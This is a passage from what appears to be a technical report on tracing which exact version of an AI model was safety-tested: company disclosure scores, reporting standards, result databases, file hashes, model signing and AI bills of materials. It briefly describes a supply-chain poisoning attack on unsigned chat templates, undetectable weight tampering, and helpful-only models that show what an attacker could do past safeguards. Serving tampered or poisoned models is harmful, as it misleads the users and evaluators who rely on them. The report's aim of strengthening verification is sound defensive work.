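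One person scored all the companies, using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source and a quotation for each score. The evidence has more than 270 entries. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores and whether similar cases were scored consistently. The co-author did not rescore the companies from scratch, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. Where every company scored zero on a question, the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples.

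The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 37, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The totals are a poor guide to whether a company identifies what it tested, because companies also earn points for such things as giving long notice before they retire a model. OpenAI and Cohere both finished ahead of Anthropic, although only Anthropic's safety document names the exact version tested. The individual questions are more informative:

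| What the company does | Companies (out of 9) |
|---|---|
| Uses model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Repeats safety tests for major releases | 6 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 |
| Names the exact version tested | 1 |
| Lets outsiders trace an answer back to an evaluation | 0 |
| Ties its usage policy to a particular version | 0 |

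Abraham and Bucknall conclude that companies test their models seriously, but that a link between the tests and the service is missing. The table supports this. Among the hosts, Replicate comes closest to supplying such a link, because it computes version identifiers from the content of each deployment.

How serious the zero for tracing answers is depends on how strictly the question is read. The question in the scoring guide is whether outsiders can use public information to connect the model in the API to a particular evaluation. For Claude Opus 4.7 they arguably can, since the API offers a fixed name and the card says that Anthropic tested the released version. In their main text, however, Abraham and Bucknall also require a way to check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind an answer match those in the evaluation. No company offers this, so Anthropic's customers can look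 up the right evaluation but have to trust the company that it applies.

### GPT-5's labels

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, mainly covers gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, OpenAI's labels for the reasoning model and the fast model behind ChatGPT's router. The API used dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, although both labels look like names that a program could call. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the card does not specify which snapshot produced its safety scores.

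The snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 is probably the released form of gpt-5-thinking, because programmers got the thinking model through the API and the date in the snapshot's name falls in the month of the launch. But an auditor couldn't be sure that the published scores came from that snapshot rather than from a slightly earlier checkpoint, and couldn't explain the difference if a repeat of the tests gave other results.

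Another of the card's labels, gpt-5-thinking-pro, refers to gpt-5-thinking run with a setting that uses more computing power in parallel, so a reader who counted labels would count the same model twice.

The fast model is harder to trace, because ChatGPT's users could not see which version they were talking to and the original system card gave no version dates. OpenAI's later *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the version of ChatGPT's default model from 15 August 2025 with an update launched on 3 October. OpenAI says its work on conversations with people in distress reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%, so the two versions differed a good deal. With these dates, a researcher who saved a conversation in September can tell that it came before the update.

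OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) also identifies its model without a date, as gpt-5.4-thinking. Abraham and Bucknall intended to use each company's most recent safety document, but they cite OpenAI's GPT-5 card even though the GPT-5.4 card was already available. This probably did not affect the score.

### Maximum scores for Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 says that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. The launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, gives claude-opus-4-7 as the name programmers use to call the model. Under Anthropic's rules, that name always refers to the same version, so other evaluators can test the same weights for as long as Anthropic offers them. The announcement also lists three cloud services that sell the model, and those services may add filters that Anthropic's tests did not include.

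There is an exception to the statement about the released snapshot. According to Abraham and Bucknall, some of the scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest that Anthropic obtained from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Suppose that three snapshots score 41%, 47% and 44% on a test of biological knowledge, and that the company releases the third. The card would then report 47%. In general, if the snapshots score s₁, s₂, …, sₖ and the released one is number r, the card reports

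M = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₖ) ≥ sᵣ.

The highest score is a sensible number for deciding whether to release a model, because if it is below a worrying level, the released snapshot's score must be too. But it is only an upper limit on the released model's score. A second group that tested claude-opus-4-7 in this example would get about 44% and might wrongly suspect that Anthropic had weakened the model since launch.

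Maximum scores are also hard to compare between models. Test results vary by chance, so a company that takes the best of ten snapshots will tend to report a higher score than one that takes the best of two, even if the models are equally capable. Anthropic could solve both problems by reporting the released snapshot's score beside the maximum.

### Checkpoints tested before release

Developers often invite outside groups to test a model before launch. For the results to be ready on launch day, testing has to begin days or weeks earlier, when the developer may still be training the model or adjusting its safeguards.

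OpenAI's o3 is the best-known example of a model that changed between testing and launch. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an early version on ARC-AGI-1, its benchmark of visual puzzles. The model scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used far more computing power. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize tested it again and measured 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was not the one tested in December, and ARC Prize now calls the early version o3-preview. Part of the drop may come from computing power rather than the weights, since the December runs used much more of it. Either way, customers who bought access to o3 did not get the system that scored 87.5%. Early reviewers of GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026 also used a different version from the one customers got.

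The early version of o3 did better than the released one. But McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that earlier snapshots are often less capable, so testing one can underestimate the released model. In a safety test, this is more dangerous than overestimating it, because evaluators could clear a weak checkpoint while the public receives a stronger one. Since the difference can go either way, readers can't correct for it unless the report describes how the two versions differ.

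### What STREAM requires

STREAM is a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities in system cards. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. One criterion covers the version tested. To meet the minimum, a report has to:

- state which versions of the model the evaluators used in each test
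- label any version that is identical to the released one
- say whether the safeguards in each version were complete, reduced or minimal

If the evaluators tested only earlier or alternative versions, they also need to estimate in the report how those versions' capabilities differ from the released model's. No established method exists for this, so STREAM accepts a short qualitative description.

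The rule about safeguards exists because tests with and without them measure different things. A test without safeguards estimates what an attacker could do after getting around them, while a test with safeguards is closer to what ordinary users experience. To test without safeguards, developers often use a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer everything. McCaslin and colleagues note that models with safeguards have sometimes scored higher than helpful-only versions on these tests, possibly because the helpful-only training damages performance. Testing only the helpful-only version could therefore underestimate what the model can do.

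McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with an invented model called Apex 2.7. Their sample entry describes a near-final version without safeguards and a final version with them, gives a date and time for each, and states that the final version is identical to the one released to the public. This is much better than a family name, but even the sample mixes date formats, giving 1/11/2024, 15/12/2024 and 1/20/2025. The second must be read day first and the third month first, so a reader can't tell whether the first means 1 November or 11 January.

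The sample also omits the name a program would use to call the released model, and STREAM's criteria do not include it. A developer could so get full credit on the version criterion and still leave an auditor guessing which snapshot to request, as with the GPT-5 card.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which came out before STREAM did. For most of the tests, two analysts graded the report independently, then settled their differences in a meeting. The researchers also invited comments from the companies. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one report, but each report met far fewer on its own. The Gemini report met at most 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to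 any one test, and the Claude report met at most 11 of 23. None of the three fully described how the testers had got the best performance out of the model, for example through prompts and tools.

Reed and colleagues also found that the name of a test can be as ambiguous as the name of a model. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, but it had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. In the version that the test's makers recommend, the model has to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have missed this improvement even if the report had described the model perfectly.

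### How outside evaluators describe their tests

STREAM is meant for developers' own reports on one kind of risk. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader checklist that any evaluator could use. Evaluators would report the specific version of the system, the components that the evaluation included and excluded, and the scaffolding (the prompts and tools around the model). They would also report what access they had and what changes would make the evaluation obsolete.

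The last question is unusual and very useful for hosted models. For example, an evaluator might write that a refusal rate no longer applies if the developer replaces the safety classifier. Readers would then know which entries to look for in the developer's changelog.

Staufer and colleagues used their framework to grade 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each topic. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators had tested but only 0.35 for access and resources, where 13 reports received 0 and the other seven received 1.

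Six of the reports came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and from government AI safety institutes such as Britain's:

| Subject of the report | What was evaluated | Access and resources |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute's first evaluations | 1 | 0 |
| METR on o1 | 1 | 1 |
| METR on Claude | 1 | 0 |
| Institutes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 1 |
| Institutes on o1 | 2 | 1 |
| METR update, January 2025 | 1 | 0 |

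The institutes' later reports scored well on the first topic. But that topic covers the evaluation's goal and the threats considered as well as the version, so a score of two points does not prove that a report named an exact snapshot. The grades are also nearly two years old, and reporting may have improved since.

The low scores for access matter because the way evaluators reach a model affects what they test and whether anyone can repeat it. If they download the weights and run them themselves, they can keep the files and choose the serving software, but their results won't reflect any filters the developer adds to its own service. If they use the public API, they test something closer to what customers get, but they can't preserve it. Before a launch, they may have to use a private endpoint that nobody else can call, and then another group can't repeat the test even with a complete record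 of it. Readers can't tell which kind of access the evaluators had if a report gives only the model's name.

Software can do some of the record-keeping. Inspect, a testing program from the UK AI Security Institute, keeps a log with the model's name, the software versions, the generation settings, the start time and a record of each question. An evaluator who uses it has most of the necessary details on file, even if the published report omits them.

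### A shared format for results

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common file format for evaluation results and a public database that uses it. Each record covers one evaluation of one model and shows who published the result, whether the evaluator was the developer or an outsider, and whether the number came from a document or directly from a test. The evaluator can attach a second file with every prompt and answer, which would let later researchers resend the prompts and compare the responses.

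The format requires a model identifier made up of the developer's name and the model's name. It also has optional fields for the platform that served the model and the software that ran it. Batzner and colleagues kept the requirements low because a stricter format would have excluded most existing results.

A valid record can still be ambiguous, because it must include its creation date but not the date of the test. A result for "deepseek/deepseek-chat" could therefore enter the database without showing which of the ten releases under that name was tested.

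Conversion programs can sometimes recover a more exact model name, but only if someone kept the evaluation log. The program for Inspect checks the name returned with the answers as well as the name the evaluator requested. In one example, it converts the name gpt-4o-mini, requested through Microsoft's Azure, to the snapshot name gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18.

### How often published results give an exact version

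The database is also the closest thing to a survey of how researchers identify the models they test. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results under 22,235 model names. Every record has a model name, but more than 98% omit the platform that served the model. That figure depends heavily on a few large sources. When Batzner and colleagues gave each of the 31 source formats equal weight, the platform appeared in 27% of records on average, and the temperature setting in 23%.

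These figures probably make researchers look more careless than they are. About 71% of the records come from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, and details in a paper's text or appendix may be missing from the database. Researchers who ran downloaded weights themselves also had no platform to name.

None of the 25 most common model names in the database contains a date. The most common, "GPT-4o", has 4,443 results and could mean any of three dated snapshots or one of the many versions in ChatGPT. The list also has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with about 600 results each, and two spellings of Gemini 2.5 Pro. So the database counts some models twice and groups different versions of others under one name. Since it is public, someone could fairly easily count how many of all the names include a date or another exact version, although the original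 papers might give more detail.

Missing details make disagreements between test results hard to resolve. Batzner and colleagues repeated tests of three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a large evaluation project at Stanford, and compared individual scores with the official ones. On one reasoning benchmark, the official records for the open-weight model Pythia contained empty answers and scores of zero, while the new runs produced text and low but non-zero scores. The cause appeared to be how the model had been served. The researchers caution that when records lack serving details, a comparison can reveal a mismatch but can't always explain it.

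The same gap appears in reports of harm. In December 2025, users found that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it is still unclear which version produced the images and which later version was supposed to fix the problem. An outsider checking the fix would not have known which versions to compare.

### A model entry that would suffice

A good entry need not be long. Suppose an evaluator measures how often a hosted model, here called Model M, refuses harmful requests. The following would let a reader call the same version, set up the same test and look for later changes:

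| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Name requested | model-m-2026-09-01, a fixed snapshot |
| Name returned | The same name with every answer |
| Service | The developer's public API, called from Germany |
| Dates of the test | 3 to 5 October 2026 |
| Relation to the release | Identical to the released version, according to the developer |
| Safeguards | The developer's standard filters, with no special access |
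| Prompt and tools | System prompt attached; no tools or web search |
| Settings | High reasoning effort; the API does not allow a choice of temperature |
| Test software | Name and version of the harness; benchmark version attached |
| Raw results | Every prompt and answer, with its time |
| Reasons to retest | A new snapshot, or an announced change to the filters |

The evaluator already knows nearly all of this, but only the developer can say whether the snapshot is identical to the released version, so the entry attributes that statement to the developer. For a chatbot whose users can't choose a snapshot, the evaluator should name the product and subscription level and rely on the dates instead of a snapshot name. For downloaded weights, the entry should instead give the exact files, their precision, the inference engine and the hardware.

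A report on a pre-release checkpoint also needs a line giving the developer's internal name for the checkpoint and a line listing what the developer changed before launch. If the developer doesn't want to reveal much about those changes, the evaluators can run a few hundred of the same prompts on the public version on launch day and publish both refusal rates side by side.

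## Hashes, signatures and AI bills of materials

The entry for Model M consists mostly of names, and a developer can attach the same name to different weights. An evaluator who has the weights can also compute a hash, an identifier that depends only on the files. Signatures identify who vouches for the files, and bills of materials describe the other parts of the system.

### How a hash identifies a model

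A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice for model files, returns 256 bits, written as 64 letters and digits. The same file gives the same string on every computer. If one bit of the file changes, about half of the 256 bits in the hash change, in no predictable pattern.

There are many more possible files than SHA-256 hashes, so some files must share a hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. The best general method would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Evaluators can therefore treat two files with the same hash as identical. If the hashes differ, evaluators can't tell how much the files differ, because changing a single weight alters the hash as thoroughly as replacing the whole model.

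A large model usually consists of many files. The developer splits the weights into several parts and adds a configuration file, the tokenizer and a chat template, which arranges the system prompt and the user's messages into the text the model reads. The simplest way to identify the whole set is with a manifest, a list of every file's name and hash. Hashing the manifest gives one string that identifies the model, because a change to any file changes its hash in the list and therefore the hash of the manifest.

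A hash tree does the same job for blocks of data. The program hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. For four blocks with hashes h₁ to h₄, where ‖ means joining two strings,

root = H( H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄) ).

Someone who trusts the root needs only h₄ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂) to check the third block. With a million blocks, 20 such hashes are enough. This helps when a machine loads only part of a model. But people comparing roots must cut the files into blocks the same way, or identical weights will give different roots.

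### Hashed versions on Hugging Face and Replicate

Hugging Face keeps each model in a Git repository, so every saved state has a commit hash. For each large file, Git stores a small pointer containing the file's SHA-256 hash, so the commit hash covers the weights too. A researcher who downloads a model by name gets the current state of the "main" branch, which the publisher can update at any time. If the researcher also gives the commit hash, they get the same files every time, as long as the publisher keeps them online. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) identifies one of its starting models this way, by revision 989aa79.

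Replicate's content-based identifiers do a similar job for a hosted service. Abraham and Bucknall report that customers can still call older versions by these hashes, so a researcher can repeat a test on the same version months later. A customer receives only text over the internet and cannot hash the files that produced it, so Abraham and Bucknall slightly overstate the benefit when they add that an evaluator who recorded the hash can verify that the served files are identical to the tested ones. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version requested. But a host that computes its identifiers from the content can't move an identifier to a new version during ordinary maintenance, as other companies do with aliases.

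This protection does not cover Replicate's "official models", which customers call in a slightly different way. According to Replicate's *official models*, the company keeps these up to date with the latest version. An evaluator who wants a repeatable test should therefore check whether the model is an official one.

### Signing a model and checking the signature

Publishing a hash next to a model helps users detect damaged downloads, but an attacker who can replace the weights can often replace the hash too. A digital signature is harder to fake because the signer computes it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot create a new one.

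Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for such signatures. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, is an industry group. Its format puts the hashes of all the model's files in one manifest, with a single signature over the whole list. Signing each file separately would let someone combine signed files from different versions. Developers can use their own keys, company certificates or Sigstore, a public service for people who don't want to look after a long-term key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains the Sigstore route, which works roughly like this:

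1. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder and writes the manifest.
2. The signer logs in with an existing account, for example at GitHub. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, issues a certificate that links a new public key to that account.
3. The program signs the manifest with the matching private key.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log called Rekor.
5. The program saves the manifest, signature, certificate and log details in one file, which the developer can publish beside the model.

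Another program checks the model by hashing the files again, comparing the hashes with the manifest, and checking the signature, certificate and log entry. Red Hat demonstrated this on IBM's Granite 3.2 2B. The check succeeded at first, but failed after the demonstrator deleted the configuration file, even though the weights were intact.

A successful check shows that someone with access to a particular account signed exactly these files, so the verifier has to know which account to expect. In Red Hat's demonstration, the user downloads IBM's Granite model, signs it with a personal account and then verifies it against that account. An attacker could sign an altered copy the same way. The tool announced in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore requires the verifier to enter the expected identity, and developers need to publish that identity somewhere verifiers trust. According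 to *Sentry* (2025), Sigstore's log includes identities as well as signatures, so a developer can search it for signatures someone else made in its name.

Evaluators can sign model files as well as developers. If an evaluator signed the files used in a test, anyone who later downloaded a copy could check that it matched the tested files. This might be the most useful application of model signing for safety reports, and it needs no cooperation from the developer if the weights are public.

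Signing a model gives less protection if the signature doesn't cover every file in the release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when developers sign the weights but not the templates and other small files that accompany them. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs prevents the attack. According to the paper, this practice is rare on open model hubs, where people treat templates as code they can edit.

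Users also have to check the signatures. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking the signatures when a server loads a model is still a manual step. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that current methods check the model's files but not the software environment the model runs in.

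### What a hash detects and what it misses

A model's hash can change even when its behaviour barely changes. Liu and Tsai found several examples in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp, Ollama and similar programs use to run models on personal computers. They converted the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to GGUF with an older and a newer version of the same conversion program. The resulting weights were identical, but the newer version wrote different descriptive data into the file, so the two files had different hashes.

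They also made compressed copies of one model on two computers, an Apple machine and a Linux machine with a different type of processor. The original file and the recipe were the same, but the results differed in three of the four compressed formats they tried. They differed because programs can calculate a·b + c in two ways. Some round once at the end, while others also round after the multiplication. The conversion program searches for the scale that gives each block of weights the smallest error, and when two scales are almost tied, the extra rounding can change which one it chooses.

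The different 4-bit copies predicted text almost equally well. Their perplexities (a measure of prediction error) were 10.744 and 10.750. The difference of 0.006 is close to its standard error of 0.005, so it could easily be due to chance. However, perplexity is weak evidence about safety. In Kaya's experiments, described earlier, the effect of compression on harmful answers depended on the particular rounding errors in a copy. An evaluator who sees a new hash should therefore rerun at least some of the safety tests before deciding that the change is harmless.

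A pharmacy's chatbot might have a system prompt with an instruction to refer questions about doses to a pharmacist. If the operator deletes that instruction, the chatbot may start recommending doses, even though the weights still have the same hash and the signature is still valid.

| Change | Hash of the weights file | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Newer conversion program | Changes | Probably none, since the weights are identical |
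| Same 4-bit conversion on another computer | Changes | Perplexity of 10.750 instead of 10.744 |
| Sentence deleted from the system prompt | Stays the same | Possibly large |
| Safety classifier removed | Stays the same | Possibly large |

The operator could also hash the prompt, and evaluators should hash it when they have it. But correcting a comma would change the hash as much as deleting a sentence about doses. People can use hashes to detect a change, but they need tests to find out whether it matters.

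### Linking a converted copy to its original

Conversion also makes the developer's signature less useful, because the signature covers only the original weights and many users download a compressed copy that someone else made. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but they could sign a sabotaged copy in the same way. To link the copy to the original, someone has to repeat the conversion and get the same hash.

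Liu and Tsai checked how often the published information would allow this. In August 2026 they examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained model files. None recorded all the information needed, but the GGUF format has no field for the compiler and processor used, and the researchers counted any file without these details as a failure. By a fairly generous count, the original weights and any other necessary data were publicly available for 148 of the 198.

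They then tried to reproduce eight compressed files from one publisher's four Qwen repositories. Using only the information on the model pages and the program's default settings, they matched one of the eight. They matched seven after adding two details: which format the publisher had used for each part of the model, and a compiler setting that controls the rounding described above. The first detail is recorded inside the published files, and the second takes a few words to write down, so publishers could fix much of the problem with little effort. Software engineers have already shown that exact reproduction is possible on a large scale. Liu and Tsai report that over 96% of packages in Debian, a version of Linux, now come out identical when someone rebuilds them.

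Publishers also need to share their calibration file, which the conversion program uses to identify the weights that matter most. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text and got slightly different numbers. Using the recomputed file changed 141 of the compressed model's 335 tensors, or blocks of weights.

An evaluator who accepts a nearly identical copy may miss tampering. In Liu and Tsai's tests, someone could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights at random without exceeding the ordinary differences between computers, and a targeted change to the embeddings went undetected by their statistical test. Requiring an exact match rules out both kinds of tampering during conversion, but does not protect against an original that was already malicious.

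A verifier who can't afford to repeat a whole conversion could check random blocks instead. If m of the N blocks are altered, the chance that k random checks miss all of them is about

(1 − m/N)ᵏ.

About 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block if an attacker has altered one block in a thousand, but only a 0.3% chance if the attacker has altered one in a million.

### Publishing the hash of secret weights

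A company that keeps its weights secret can still publish their hash. Cryptographers call this a commitment:

c = H(W ‖ r)

Here W is the weights and r is a random string that the company also keeps secret. The company cannot later produce different weights that fit c, and outsiders can't learn anything useful about W from c. The random string matters when people might guess W. For example, if a company sold an unmodified open-weight model without saying so and published a hash of W alone, anyone could hash the public files and see that the two hashes matched.

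A commitment could be useful to an auditor. Suppose an evaluator computes c on the developer's own machines before a test and prints it in the report. A regulator who later gets access to the weights and r can confirm that they are the weights the evaluator tested. The same method could show whether the developer released the tested checkpoint or a later one, provided someone independent can hash both.

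But publishing c doesn't prove which model customers reach. The company could commit to W and run a smaller model, W′, on its servers. It could also attach c to every answer from W′, since customers can't compute the hash of the weights from the text they receive. To show that W produced a particular answer, the company needs a proof of the calculation or a signed report from the hardware.

### The G7 list of minimum elements

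A signature covers a set of files, but a chatbot also depends on databases, software and services from several companies. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of such parts, and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and datasets. Their main purpose is security. *Your Model Is a Dependency* (Soto Valero, 2026) gives the example of Log4j, widely used software in which a serious flaw was discovered in December 2021. Organisations with an inventory could say within hours where they used Log4j. An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw in a model would want companies to be able to identify where they use that model just as quickly.

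In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. Its publishers include the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the equivalent agencies of the other six G7 countries, working with the European Commission. They list 50 elements in seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself: author, signature, tool, date |
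| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system, its parts and how data moves between them |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, training, properties and licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | The origin, content and sensitivity of datasets |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and known flaws |
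| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

The cluster on models is the most relevant to identification. It has separate elements for a model's name, which people read, and its identifier (which can be a commit hash), which programs use to look up the model. If the producer gives no version, whoever fills in the record should enter "unknown". A model can have several producers, such as one company that trained it and another that fine-tuned it. Lineage, which covers models used for distillation as well as fine-tuning, goes in the model description with the model's abilities and limitations rather than in its own element. This would make it harder to search for a parent model with a program.

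Authors may fill in the hash element by hashing the weights, the model file or "other model related artifacts", so two people could honestly record different hashes for the same model. OpenSSF's format avoids this by listing each file with its own hash. None of the 50 elements is specifically for a system prompt, although an author could list the prompt among the system's components.

The group considered including an element for autonomy, meaning how far a system makes decisions without a person. It agreed that the element could help people judge how much damage a compromised system might do, but left it out, expecting countries to deal with autonomy in different ways, including through safety rules.

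Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue in *Driving AI Transparency* that the guidance is a poor minimum because it is voluntary. They also consider elements such as "security controls" too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. Their own, shorter starting list for models includes name, version, identifiers, a hash or similar check, supplier, original creator and lineage. This list would probably serve an evaluator almost as well, and it gives lineage its own field. But it leaves security controls, where a safety classifier would be recorded, for later work.

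The law firm Morgan Lewis expects the G7 list to matter anyway, because customers may copy it into contracts and purchasing rules (*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026).

### SPDX and CycloneDX

The G7 group did not specify a file format. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the general guidance for all software, names two that are in wide use, SPDX and CycloneDX. Both can describe AI models, but they are organised differently:

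| | SPDX | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Maintained by | Linux Foundation | OWASP, a software security nonprofit, with the standards body Ecma |
| Formal standard | ISO/IEC 5962:2021 | ECMA-424 |
| How a model appears | As a package with extra fields for AI | As a component, with a model card inside the record |
| How a parent model appears | As a separate item, joined by a stated relationship | In the component's own history |

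SPDX added its AI fields in 2024, so its 2021 ISO standard does not include them. SPDX also has a field for autonomy, which the G7 group left out. CycloneDX keeps most facts about a model in one place, which makes a short record easier to read, while SPDX may suit a complicated family of models better. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format. The choice of format matters much less for identifying a tested model than whether someone fills in the version, hash and parent.

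### A sample record for a chatbot

Suppose a company sells PharmaDesk, an invented chatbot for pharmacies. It runs on the equally invented Model M, which the company reaches through the API of a developer called Example AI. An evaluator has tested the chatbot, and the company writes a record based on the G7 list:

| Element | Entry | What it cannot capture |
|---|---|---|
| System name and version | PharmaDesk 2.3 | Changes at Example AI, which don't alter this number |
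| System components | Model M; medicines database of 28 September 2026; system prompt, with its hash | Instructions that Example AI adds to the prompt |
| Model producer | Example AI | Other companies that helped to train the model |
| Model identifier | model-m-2026-09-01 | Whether the model behind the name has stayed the same |
| Model hash value | Unknown | Which weights produce the answers |
| Model description (lineage) | Unknown | Any parent model and its known weaknesses |
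| Security controls | PharmaDesk's answer filter, version 1.4 | Example AI's hidden safety classifiers |
| Infrastructure software | PharmaDesk's server software | Example AI's routing and serving software |
| Security metrics | Refused 96% of 500 requests for dangerous doses, 3 to 5 October 2026 | The tester's settings and method |
| SBOM timestamp | 6 October 2026 | Anything that changed afterwards |

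If the chatbot's refusal rate fell to 80% in November, an evaluator could use this record to rule out changes to PharmaDesk's prompt, filter and database. The remaining possible causes would be changes to Example AI's weights, classifiers or routing, which the record doesn't cover.

Under CISA's general guidance, authors should distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. PharmaDesk's maker enters "unknown" for the hash because it has never had the weights. Example AI would have to write "withheld" in its own record. From these entries, a reader can tell which company to ask for the hash.

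CISA also allows a record to link to separate records for its components. Example AI could use these to list each classifier's version number and the date it came into use, which would fill some of the gaps without revealing how the classifiers work. Readers would still have to trust Example AI to keep the list accurate.

### How complete the records are

There is little evidence yet about how many companies keep AI bills of materials. Friedman and Leiserson mention several companies that sell tools for making them, and say they know of more than one major contractor that claims to use them internally. Soto Valero cites a 2026 survey of 26 large banks in which fewer than half had a central, software-based inventory of their AI. Banks are used to close supervision, so other industries may well be further behind.

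Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, measured how much of an AI bill of materials a program can fill in from public information. They ran an OWASP generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The generator writes a CycloneDX record and scores its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

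| Information | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Name, version and package identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text, so a completeness score can make a record look better than it is. The score can also understate what publishers documented. Seven of the model-card fields, including intended use, were empty in every record. At least some publishers had very likely described an intended use, so the generator probably doesn't extract it.

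The score's more serious weakness for evaluators is that the fields Erfan and colleagues list include neither a parent model nor a hash of the weights. A publisher could therefore raise a model's score considerably without making it easier to tell which files an evaluator tested.

### Cost, secrecy and staleness

Hashing a model is quick. At a gigabyte per second, the 404-gigabyte version of DeepSeek's R1 would take about seven minutes. There is more to check when many companies contribute to one model and each adds a signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* mentions models with dozens of contributors. Collecting the other information in a bill of materials probably costs more than the computing, especially if every customer asks for a different list. Friedman and Leiserson worry that without an agreed minimum, companies will spend money on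 data that does little to reduce risk.

Secrecy is a stronger objection. Many of the largest developers treat their training data and their models' lineage as trade secrets, so these fields will often be empty for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields anyway and have authors mark the gaps, in the hope that customers start to ask about them. Objections that information was sensitive have already weakened a US rule on internet-connected cars. According to Morgan Lewis, the proposed rule would have made companies file a bill of materials every year, but the final rule only required them to keep supporting documents and provide them on request. A similar rule for AI would help regulators but not outside researchers.

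However, the secrecy argument applies much less to the fields that identify a version. Competitors would learn a lot from a list of training data, but almost nothing from a salted hash (the commitment described above), a version number or the date of a new classifier. Companies could publish these identifying fields and keep the rest confidential.

The hardest problem for hosted systems is keeping the bill of materials up to date. CISA recommends a new one for every software version, but concedes that cloud services change so often that this could overwhelm both the companies that write the records and those that receive them. OpenAI's system_fingerprint field took 163 different values in two months under one dated model name. If each value marked a new build, OpenAI would have had to issue more than two records a day for that model alone. Friedman and Leiserson also accept that an AIBOM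 describes what a system is built from and can't fully capture its state or behaviour at a particular moment.

CISA suggests that providers could supply records through an API, as snapshots of the software. An evaluator's test program could then request a new record at the start and end of each test and save both with the results. If the two differed, the evaluator would know that the provider had changed something during the test. The evaluator would still miss any change the provider left out of its records.

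## Identifying a model from its answers

A customer of a hosted model cannot hash its weights and has to trust the provider's records. But the customer can still send the service questions and study the answers. Models differ in their wording and in many other small patterns, so their answers contain some evidence of which model produced them.

Outsiders use a model's answers for three purposes, each requiring a different comparison. To find out which known model a service uses, they need sample answers from many candidates. To check that a host serves the model it advertises, they need answers from a trusted copy of that model, called the reference. To find out whether a service has changed since last month, they need last month's answers from the same service.

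### Asking a model its name

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is, but many models answer incorrectly. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 that did. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind. One likely reason is that developers train models on text that other models generated.

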